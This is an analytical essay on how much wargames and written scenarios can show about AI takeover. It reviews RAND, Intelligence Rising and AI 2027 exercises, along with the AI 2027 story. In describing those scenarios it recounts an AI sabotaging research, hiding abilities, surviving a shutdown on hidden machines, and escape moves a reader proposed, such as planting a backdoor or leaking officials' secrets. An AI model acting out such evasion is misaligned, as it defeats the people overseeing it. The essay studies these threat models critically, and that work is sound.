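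A single run of a game can mislead even when the rules are rigid. In a student game at the college, a small Red force badly beat a larger Blue fleet because Red rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2^5, or about three in ten thousand. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. An analyst who ran the game a thousand times would see that the result was a fluke, but most games are played only once.

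Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage", and the college's Global War Game of 2000 was an example. Its scenario put Blue on the brink of war, where only very fast decisions could prevent catastrophic losses. A few experts on the control staff played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, which let Blue strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The official report praised the networked computers that had made such speed possible. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the unrealistic play of the national leadership invalidated this judgement, even though nobody had cheated or changed a die roll. A takeover exercise would have the same flaw if its staff played a government that took a week over every decision, and the staff then concluded that AI systems win because they are fast.

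Collecting more games does not necessarily help. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it came up in different games. But it was mostly recording the comments of senior experts, and the same experts attended game after game and repeated themselves. Counting events can also mislead. In an example Rubel admits is contrived, two games both end with several ships of a new type sunk. Only the first is evidence about the ships, because its umpires were testing the ships' defences, while umpires in the second sank ships on purpose to see how headquarters handled the reports.

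The opposite mistake is to ignore what Rubel calls "whispers", results that are subtle or threatening. Games at the college in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly showed that a fleet sent to relieve the Philippines would need island bases along the way, but the US Navy took many years to abandon its plan to sail there directly. Rubel also thinks writers on Midway have focused on the wrong moment. He defends the umpires' decision about the bomb hits, and is more troubled that the planners seem to have ignored someone's question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones during the raid. The account of that question also comes from Fuchida.

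Rubel's definition is hard to apply to AI takeover because people can confirm that knowledge was useful only after they have acted on it and seen what happened. Since there has been no real takeover to compare with a game, an analyst can check only how the staff ran and interpreted the game, and any of the game's assumptions that can be tested separately.

### Games that deceive

Downes-Martin and colleagues call a game valid if its objectives are suited to gaming and drive its design, its staff run it as designed and report on it honestly and completely, and its sponsor accepts it as valid. The last condition is a mistake because it lets a sponsor make a sound game invalid by rejecting it. In a separate paper for the group, Downes-Martin instead counts acceptance as part of a game's utility, which makes more sense.

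The group says a game has utility if people act on it with an observable effect, or if the participants gain something from it. Utility can also be negative, and the group was especially worried about games that look valid and lead an intelligent sponsor into a bad decision. It borrowed three risk factors from David Goodstein's work on scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers depend on the result, and nobody expects to reproduce the experiment exactly. The group found all three in military wargaming. The same factors are easy to find among people who study AI takeover, whether those people expect it or dismiss it. The factors do not prove dishonesty, and the group says that people often deceive with good intentions, because they are sure they are right and try to avoid anything that might contradict them.

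Its safeguards include an independent board to review the analysis, an outside archive that logs every change to the data, and tests of how much the results depend on doubtful assumptions. The group also advises designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the findings, but not to let those preconceptions drive the results. Doing both reliably seems very difficult.

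### What repetition adds

In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published *The First Battle of the Next War*, a report on a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran the game 24 times under the same rules. Three runs used a "base scenario" with the most likely assumptions, and the others varied those assumptions. In most scenarios the invasion failed, but all sides suffered heavy losses. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships.

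One run shows why the designers repeated the game. A player on the Chinese side tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, and lost the invasion fleet after one turn. If that had been the only game, the designers would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless. Other strategies worked much better for China. Many came from outside players, who tried ideas the designers had not thought of. Most of these ideas failed, but a few improved on the best strategy so far.

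Cancian and colleagues explain how they based combat results on evidence instead of the referees' judgement. For supersonic anti-ship missiles, they assumed that 15 per cent fail at launch. The targeted ships then fire two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Another 10 per cent of missiles go astray, and jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70 per cent of the rest. They added small chances of a disastrous mistake by either side and produced a table for a 20-sided die. For every 25 missiles, a roll of 1 to 6 means no hits, and a 20 destroys the whole group of ships.

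Because the designers published these figures, readers can check them, which they could not do if the game were classified. The chance that any one missile hits is 0.85 × 0.3² × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 2 per cent. If the missiles succeed or fail independently, 25 of them should score no hits well over half the time, but the table puts the chance of this at only 30 per cent. Its printed percentages also add up to 95. The designers may have included something that they do not mention, since they refer readers to the project's leaders for many technical details. But the table, which they use to illustrate how hard surface ships are to defend, makes hits more likely than their stated assumptions do.

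The varied runs are most useful for showing what the outcome depends on. Cancian and colleagues identify four conditions for defeating the invasion, including American use of bases in Japan and a Taiwanese army that holds its ground. The runs do not show that the invasion would probably fail, because the designers chose which scenarios to include. If they had added ten pessimistic scenarios, the invasion could have failed in few runs instead of most, without any change in the real military balance.

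All 24 runs left some questions out. Breaking Defense (2022) reported while the project was under way that most games covered three to four weeks of fighting and that the designers had ruled out nuclear weapons, so the results provide no evidence about whether such a war would turn nuclear. The designers also left out a blockade, which CSIS later studied in 26 more games and described in *Lights Out?*. According to an excerpt in Small Wars Journal (2025), 21 of those games used a grid that paired levels of Chinese escalation with levels of American and Taiwanese response. Such a grid makes it much easier to see which combinations nobody tried.

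### Four takeovers in twelve runs

Suppose that the organisers of a takeover exercise run it twelve times under the same rules, and the AI side wins four times. They might report a takeover rate of 33 per cent. But another twelve runs could easily produce two wins or seven. Let p be the share of games that the AI side would win in a very long series. Four wins in twelve would be an unsurprising result for any value of p that satisfies

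|4/12 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/12)

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Solving for p gives a range from about 14 to 61 per cent, known as a Wilson interval. The range narrows slowly as the number of runs grows.

| Runs | Wins for the AI side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 14% to 61% |
| 48 | 16 | 22% to 47% |
| 120 | 40 | 26% to 42% |
| 1,200 | 400 | 31% to 36% |

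Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Suppose the AI side wins six of twelve games without the safeguard and one of twelve with it. Even if the safeguard did nothing, a gap at least this large would appear about 7 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that the games are independent. If the same six people play every game and learn from each one, the organisers have less information than they would from the same number of independent games.

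Even a perfectly measured frequency describes only the game. Suppose each run has one escape attempt, which succeeds on a die roll of five or six, and every escape leads to takeover. The AI side will win a third of games in the long run. If real audits miss only one disguised copy in twenty, the figure should be 5 per cent, far outside the interval. Errors of this size are quite possible. Hanley's paper for the 2017 working group cites comparisons by Wayne Hughes of the Naval Postgraduate School, in which figures from structured exercises differed from combat data by factors of 3, 5, 7 or more. More runs, even thousands with language models, would not remove such errors.

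### Can role-play predict decisions?

The best evidence that games can predict anything comes from experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Green took real disputes, disguised most of them, and asked people to choose the actual outcome from a list. Some students used their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, received the same material by email. Other students met to play the parties to the dispute and argued until they reached a decision or ran out of time, and their decision counted as the forecast. Across six disputes, role-play was right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and unaided students 28 per cent.

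Critics suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Green therefore added three disputes of types that game theorists had tried to forecast. He also dropped one of the first study's cases, in which the parties did not interact. The figures below are percentages of correct forecasts.

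| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment by a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
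| River water shared by Syria and Iraq | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play was the most accurate method in all eight disputes. The most common role-play result was right in seven of them, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in only three. More experienced game theorists did no better than others. The results would have surprised most of the 77 people Green asked what they expected. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for the game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play.

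The comparison with game theory is weaker than it looks. Green found no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so the experiments tested what such experts do with an emailed problem, often in less than forty minutes. Only 21 of the 558 game theorists he first approached sent any forecasts, and he did not pay them. The role-players also had an advantage unrelated to acting out the conflict. In the steel company dispute, ten people worked on each role-play forecast, some groups for an hour, whereas a student working alone took about 15 minutes. Spending more time did not help the game theorists, but having more people may have helped the role-players.

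Other doubts concern how far the results apply. Eight disputes is a small sample, and the 95 per cent interval for seven successes in eight ranges from 53 to 98 per cent. For six of the disputes, the researchers wrote the list of possible decisions after the real one was known. J. Scott Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory. But Armstrong had supplied some of that study's cases and data, and in 2005 Green could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's. Reasoning systematically from similar past conflicts is a cheaper alternative to role-play, and forecasters who did this in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, were right 45 per cent of the time.

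The experiments support using role-play to forecast a single decision by people in a conflict, such as whether a company would tell a regulator about an escaped AI system. They provide much less support for forecasting a whole scenario. If each of five decisions has a 62 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is about 9 per cent. Organisers would do better to have ten or more groups play each important decision and take the most common answer. If that method really is right seven times in eight, the chance of getting all five right rises to about 51 per cent.

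The evidence does not directly support forecasts of what an AI system would do, because the students had to imagine being nurses, managers or government officials, whose wishes and fears they could largely share.

### Questions that a game can settle

A few findings need little interpretation. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. The rule applied outside the game, and the officials who needed to know it were taking part. A takeover exercise might similarly reveal a problem that a phone call could confirm the next morning, such as that two AI companies have no agreed way to warn each other, or that nobody at a regulator knows who can order a shutdown.

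A single run can also disprove a claim that something never happens under the rules. If a company says its response plan leaves an escaped system no way to obtain money, and Red's players find a way using only moves that both sides have accepted, the plan has a gap. The company can still argue that the rules were unrealistic, but it has to say which rule and why. Failing to find a gap is much weaker evidence, because other players might have found one.

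A game can't reveal an AI system's abilities and goals, because the organisers have to decide those before play starts. Wargamers disagree about how far games can go beyond raising questions. As Cancian and colleagues describe the debate, Peter Perla sees games as part of a cycle, raising questions that military exercises and mathematical analysis then explore. Jon Compton thinks a game built on tested models and played repeatedly can itself serve as analysis. The CSIS team followed Compton, but it could draw on missile tests, past landings and decades of combat records. Designers of takeover games have far less evidence, so Perla's approach suits them better for now. For example, if a game's result depends on whether an audit would catch a disguised copy of the AI, the next step is to hide some harmless copies in a real network and see how many the auditors find.

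## What have AI takeover exercises tested so far?

AI takeover exercises have mostly tested how people might behave in a crisis or a race. Before play begins, the designers have already decided much of what the AI system can do. Three series are documented well enough to judge: the Robot Insurgency exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation; Intelligence Rising, a game developed largely by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge; and an exercise by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*. RAND's designers scripted the AI system's actions. In Intelligence Rising, a die roll usually decides whether the AI system is safe, and in the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI system. The way each exercise represents the AI system limits what it can show about takeover.

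### A rogue AI in the script

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The exercise is part of a series about the day after a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has no agreed definition, but the term often means AI that can match people at every intellectual task. The team expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, so it wanted to learn what officials would need to know during a crisis, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans they should write beforehand.

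Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise designed for 10 to 16 people, who needed no preparation. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computer systems worldwide, and were now taking over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

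The players' advice depended heavily on who or what they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to mobilise in case China also moved against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise and cooperate with China at the same time. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines selectively but thought the government had little ability to do so. All four also wanted a back channel to China for this kind of emergency.

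Researchers could check findings like these with a few phone calls. For example, they could find out whether anyone in Washington has a list of the robots and control systems in use and a way to reach the companies that run them.

The players' recommendations in the first turn did not change the second. A group that isolated every suspect data centre would still have learned a week later that the agents had spread. No player controlled the agents, so nobody had to find a way around the measures. Many participants thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, and Smith and colleagues attribute this to the extent of the spread "that the scenario presented". The designers chose that situation, so the participants' pessimism is not evidence that an AI system could bring it about, and RAND does not claim that it is. The team writes that it deliberately emphasised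 loss of control because of the possible scale of the harm, although it is unclear how such a risk might arise.

The four runs had quite different participants. In the third, nine of the twelve were junior analysts, and none had been a senior government principal. In the fourth, all eleven were current or former government principals or staff. Agreement between those two groups is therefore more informative than agreement between two similar groups would be. Over the whole series, however, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, so the exercises provide less evidence about how officials behave than their setting suggests.

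RAND also made "small changes" to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, but Smith and colleagues do not list them. The warning that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications everyone needed for a response came up in only one run, so it may have depended on who took part or which version they played. The changes hardly matter for findings that came up in all four runs.

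The team plans to rerun the scenario with an added defense, such as better-protected infrastructure or a tool that quickly identifies who is behind an attack. This would be a much better use of repeat runs. But if nobody plays the AI agents, the designers will still have to decide how much the new defense hampers the agents.

### A race that ends with dice

The opponents in Intelligence Rising can respond, but they are all human. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. It gives the game two purposes, exploring plausible AI futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risks. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre where several of the designers worked, adds a third, letting decision-makers "stress-test their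 assumptions".

The game began as unstructured role-play. It was given rules at a five-day workshop in 2019, and the core rules changed little during the 43 games. Two teams play governments, normally those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. Each team writes two policy actions in its own words and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. The chart ends with "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others' and can keep some of them secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

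This exercise is a real wargame because teams can spy on each other, break treaties or go to war, and the other teams have to deal with the consequences. Companies usually raced, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. A side that was losing the race often attacked the leader before the leader could finish. In about a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement.

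The AI system makes no moves. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each team rolls, and a single unsafe result makes the ending bad. Nobody has to work out how an unsafe system would defeat people trying to stop it.

The dice rule also strongly affects what the game appears to show about races. Suppose a facilitator gives each system an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The game then ends well 80 per cent of the time if one team deploys, but only 51 per cent of the time (0.8³) if three do. This rule assumes that safe systems cannot contain an unsafe one, and rolling separately for each system assumes that they fail independently. Companies that use the same training methods might instead succeed or fail together, in which case three deployments would be little more dangerous than one. Both assumptions may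 be right, but playing the game does not test them.

Other findings also follow partly from the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that AI companies outpace governments in most games, but they also write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They find that China can nationalise its companies more easily than the United States can, but when an American team tries this, their facilitators make it pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. This is a reasonable way to model American politics, but it means the finding adds no evidence beyond the assumption. The players' behaviour under these conditions is more informative, such as how often a government fails to act early when it could have.

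The most striking result is that no team ever chose to delay deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered a team that option in almost every game and many players worried about AI safety in real life. Few findings about AI takeover have been repeated so many times. If teams delayed in more than about 7 per cent of such games, a run of 40 independent games without a delay would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

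Even so, it may be what Rubel calls a game artifact, because deployment is the climax and a team that waits may give up its last chance to win. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also write that pausing earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced systems, often prevented a catastrophe, so some players did hold back when more of the game remained. An early pause might also be easier because several teams can agree to it, whereas a team that delays alone at the end lets a rival take the lead. Adding a few turns after the deployment decision would help separate these explanations.

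The three facilitators filled in a documentation form after only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game, and they wrote the paper with a fourth researcher who had not run any games. That researcher had each of them list their answers separately before they compared notes, but the three had been exchanging lessons for years. The researchers acknowledge these limits, including that the facilitators' double role meant "pushing narratives in particular directions".

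The choice of players causes a similar problem. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the players were from Europe and North America and felt more comfortable playing Western roles. The finding that China acts more consistently than the United States to reduce risk therefore mainly reflects how these players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate.

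### A player in the AI's seat

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays the AI system. More than 200 people have taken part, according to SHRM, a human resources association that lists the exercise in a directory. The project offers the exercise through a request form. Most public descriptions of how games unfold come from participants, who are probably more likely to write about a dramatic game than a dull one.

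A session of the AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise lasts three to four hours, and each half-hour turn covers one to three months, according to the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Players take the roles of the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. A facilitator called "Reality" plays everyone else and rules on contested actions, rolling dice if the outcome is uncertain. In practice this is close to free adjudication, because the facilitator decides when an outcome is uncertain enough for dice.

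In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI system in a group of about a dozen. Adler first rolled dice for the system's values and got an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. Its abilities then grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players did to each other in the early rounds. Adler thinks a real superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have come up with better plans.

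The people playing the AI systems are free to choose their actions, and they have sometimes made choices that nobody would have scripted. In one game, all the AI systems had goals their developers had not intended, but they refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control those successors. In another, the player running an American AI withheld further research until people the AI trusted were in charge. In a third, an AI with good values kept announcing that it was hiding its abilities. This horrified the other players, who thought it was an enemy, but its player said afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition.

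The way such a game represents the AI's abilities can favour either side. A human playing the AI will miss plans that a superintelligence would find, which favours the humans. But the facilitator has to judge whether the plans of an AI supposedly smarter than anyone present would work, and a generous facilitator could approve almost anything. In one session, the AI gained control early by advising everyone who mattered and exploiting their quarrels, but one participant was unsure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. A participant in an earlier game thought that the timing of superhuman persuasion greatly affected the outcome. The result may therefore depend on an assumption about the AI's abilities that the players cannot test.

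The roll for the AI's values can matter even more. A game played at a conference in November 2024 ended well, but the participant who played the head of OpenAI credited this to a lucky roll that gave the AI almost ideal values, and thought the same decisions would have led to disaster with worse ones. Organisers would therefore learn little from a simple count of AI victories. Suppose an AI with bad values wins 80 per cent of its games and one with good values never tries to take over. If the AI is assigned bad values in 70 per cent of games, takeover occurs in 56 per cent of them, but if that share falls to 30 per cent, takeover occurs in only 24 per cent, even though nobody plays differently. Organisers should report results separately for AIs with different values.

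The instructions to the human side matter too. In a wargame with free play, Blue's players normally try to win. Here each player is asked to do what the real person or institution would do, because the stated aim is to build the most plausible future. The participant who played the head of OpenAI put limited effort into safety, reasoning that the real one would have done the same. When the company tried to warn the president, the person in that role was too busy with foreign affairs to answer. Both may be good guesses about real people, but if the humans lose because players expect leaders to be careless, the loss partly reflects that expectation.

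Two other sessions changed this assumption. In the first, the players assumed an American administration that was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government while everyone else behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. Someone who played in both thought the difference was bargaining power. The United States led in computing power and could offer China a share of the benefits in return for a pause, whereas China had little to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the risk. The game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of its organisers thought China could have played more boldly.

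These results show that the exercise does not always end in takeover. They are weak evidence about governments, because there was only one game of each kind. If the two sides had an even chance in both versions, this pair of results would occur a quarter of the time. The goals of the AI systems may also have differed between the games. The organisers assumed a competent American government in the first game, so its success shows that a pause could work under the facilitator's rules, but not that a real government could arrange one.

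### An ending the players agreed on

In one game based on *AI 2027*, the players in Washington included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI system openly went rogue, which gave everyone a very clear warning. The players responded by unplugging AI servers around the world, but this took a few months, and by then a superintelligent AI was hiding on a handful of computers. In the discussion at the end, they counted the game as a loss. They largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everybody and regain power through hacking, manipulating people or some method that they would never think of.

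Only the first part of this story was played out. The players chose a shutdown, but it was slow and a copy of the AI survived. The slowness is a useful finding if it reflects real obstacles, and people who run data centres could say whether it does. The players made no moves in the second part, in which the AI goes from a few hidden computers to lasting power over humanity. Nobody had to explain how the AI would obtain electricity or money, and the players on the human side had no chance to hunt for it.

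The players filled a gap with their own opinion, which is common when a game runs out of time. They did not override anything, because no die or rule had given a different result. But their opinion would have been the same whether the AI was hiding on five computers or five thousand, and it gives investigators nothing to check. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the game reached at most a Bounded loss of control, and the players then added the Strict loss of control themselves.

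There is a serious argument for their view. A beginner can safely predict that a chess grandmaster will win without predicting a single move, and a superintelligence might be further above the players than a grandmaster is above a beginner. But the prediction also depends on the position, since even a grandmaster cannot win with only a king. An AI on a few machines, in a world that has unplugged its data centres and is looking for it, might be in a similarly hopeless position, or it might only need to wait. Agreeing about its intelligence was not enough for the players to tell which. They had also switched off all the other AI systems that might have helped them find it, so a different choice earlier could have changed the position considerably.

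The same objection would apply if the players had agreed that investigators would certainly find the last copy. In either case, the organisers could have reported that a copy survived the shutdown and listed the players' forecast separately.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a victory for the AI. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a post by the designer of a planned game for several factions, rejects the idea that a faction should win by controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, since the exercise is supposed to treat superintelligence as a threat to everyone. The designer considers giving each faction precise victory conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI meets its own. The alternative is to set none and see what happens, which seemed more scientific to the designer but less satisfying. Somebody would then have to decide afterwards who won, as the players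 in Washington did.

### Exercises by governments and laboratories in 2026

Governments have taken up the format that RAND used. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members facing a simulated crisis. The stated aim was to help them engage practically with emerging AI risks, which doesn't require a free opponent. Because officials filled every seat, the exercises should also give a better picture of how governments would respond than exercises with junior analysts could.

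In October 2026 Axios reported that leading executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were "privately gaming out scenarios for a public and political revolt" after an AI catastrophe (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event*, 2026). Wilkins (2026) compared these exercises to the Pentagon's war games in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*. The companies thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and they expected it within 6 to 12 months.

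These exercises start with the catastrophe, so they can test only what happens next. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, complains that news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat, and compares the coverage with thirty years of warnings about cyber disasters. The criticism is fair when applied to the exercises, because assuming a catastrophe provides no evidence of how likely it is. The executives' forecast is a different kind of evidence. They know more than outsiders about what their unreleased systems can do, but they also have an interest in how politicians respond, and according to Lawson the preparations include a rush to educate members of Congress.

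The sessions are private, so outsiders cannot judge whether anyone is free to play an angry public or a hostile Congress. Staff who play their own company's critics may well make them easier to satisfy than the real ones.

### The exercises compared

The three documented series differ as follows.

| | Robot Insurgency | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' aim | Learn what officials would need in an AI crisis | Explore AI futures and raise awareness of risks | Play out the most plausible future |
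| Who controls the AI system? | The script | Nobody, though dice decide whether it is safe | A player, with values set by dice |
| Is there a free human opponent? | No | Yes, rival governments and companies | Yes, but players should act as the real actors would |
| Do moves change later events? | No, the second turn is fixed | Yes | Yes |
| Are the rules public? | The format and a summary of the scenario | An outline, with much left to the facilitator | An outline, with the exercise itself available on request |
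| Who analyses the games? | RAND analysts, using notes from every run | The designers, with forms for 17 of 43 games | Mostly participants, each describing their own games |

None of these groups has yet combined an AI player that can act freely with a full record of the rulings. The exercise that gave its AI player the most freedom has the weakest public record. RAND had a note-taker at every session, but its players faced no opponent. The Hugging Face exercise that Epstein studied had a complete log, but its players followed a script.

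A record of the facilitator's decisions would be the easiest missing piece to add. An assistant at an AI Futures Project game could keep this log. Readers could then see whether the pause in the American-led game held because the players enforced it or because the facilitator ruled that it would.

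## Do written takeover scenarios survive the same scrutiny?

In a written scenario, the author makes the rulings that a facilitator would make in a wargame, with no assistant to log them. Outsiders can judge only the text and what the author later says about it. Two prominent texts from 2025 differ in how much readers can check. *AI 2027* contains many dates and figures, while *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offers much less. The book uses a story about an AI called Sable to illustrate a general argument, which could be right even if the story does not hold up.

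### Where *AI 2027* divides

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its AI models to speed up work on the next. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the race between the two countries tightens. In March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which programs better than any human and reasons in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. Its goals differ from those its developers intended, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

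Tests by OpenBrain's staff suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that could expose it, and probes of its internal workings detect a suspicious amount of thinking about deception and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
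|---|---|---|
| The committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| What OpenBrain does | Makes quick fixes and ignores further warnings | Locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, and brings in dozens of outside experts |
| What Agent-4 does | Builds Agent-5, which is loyal to it | Mostly sticks to its tasks, tells lies that the experts expose, and lets people shut it down |
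| China's wish for a mutual slowdown | The president refuses because America is winning | The two countries fail to agree |
| Outcome | AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, then kill almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control, with the help of American AI systems that share their goals |

Changing two of the ten votes is therefore enough to replace extinction with human control. In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the human side responds most weakly just after the vote. Safety staff send urgent memos that nobody acts on. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the president turns the offer down even though most Americans favour talks. In December 2027, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down, but nobody tries. *AI 2027* attributes this passivity to the circumstantial evidence against Agent-4 and to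 China being only two months behind. These reasons are believable, but independent players on the human side would have had several chances to act differently.

In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 doesn't resist when people lock its memory and later switch it off, even though it runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has half a million copies at work. In each ending, the side that has to lose stops resisting at the point where resistance would disrupt the plot.

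The race ending is more careful in other respects. It does not need an AI that can talk anyone into anything, and AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. AI 2027 also says the story should be more optimistic if the AI systems that take over AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, because people would then notice bad goals much more easily. It describes ways other than neuralese that the reasoning could become unreadable, such as training that teaches models to make their written thoughts look harmless. A critic can examine each of these separately, and none requires the original story to be right about neuralese.

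### A forecast with unlikely details

*AI 2027* is presented as a forecast, with the stated goal of "predictive accuracy". Eli Lifland, one of its writers, gives a more qualified account in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). He says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On large questions, such as whether the AI's goals would go wrong and how far governments would get involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls thinking there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that an AI would end up with the particular goals in the story.

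A realistic story needs some surprises, even though each particular surprise will probably be wrong. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A story that chose the most likely outcome every month would leave it out, but the chance of five years passing without such an event is only 0.97^60, or about 16 per cent. This is a good defence against critics who pick out one strange detail. However, it leaves readers unsure which details the conclusion depends on, and the writers could have helped by marking them.

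The writers took some precautions against steering the story towards a predetermined ending. They wrote it one period at a time, then scrapped the result and did it again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They say they were not aiming for any particular outcome. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then added the slowdown ending to show what success might look like and to avoid seeming overconfident. Lifland agreed with the interviewer that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown ending than it should.

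### An answer from the games

A reader in an online discussion raised a good objection to Agent-4's surrender. Agent-4 knows how its developers detect bad goals and can read the company's network traffic, so it should have seen the investigation coming. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had considered this problem and left the story unchanged. The writer suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, that the committee might have acted where Agent-4 couldn't see, and that trying to escape would have been very risky.

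The reader then listed moves that seemed less risky. Agent-4 could have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked embarrassing facts about the committee's more cautious members. The reader added that locking the memory would have taken planning and testing that would be hard to hide from the system in charge of security. The writer called the objection the best so far. He or she replied that none of these things had happened in the team's wargames, but admitted that the players might have lacked imagination.

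The games are some evidence, because someone in each game had a reason to look for such moves. If the AI was caught in all of about 25 games and never tried such a move, the true rate among similar players is probably below 11 per cent. But if it was caught in only five games, the rate could be as high as 45 per cent. The reply did not include the number of games in which the AI was caught.

A larger sample would not help much, because human players will miss plans that hundreds of thousands of copies of a superhuman hacker would find. But if players on the AI's side seldom think of planting a way back in during these games, real security staff may not think of looking for one.

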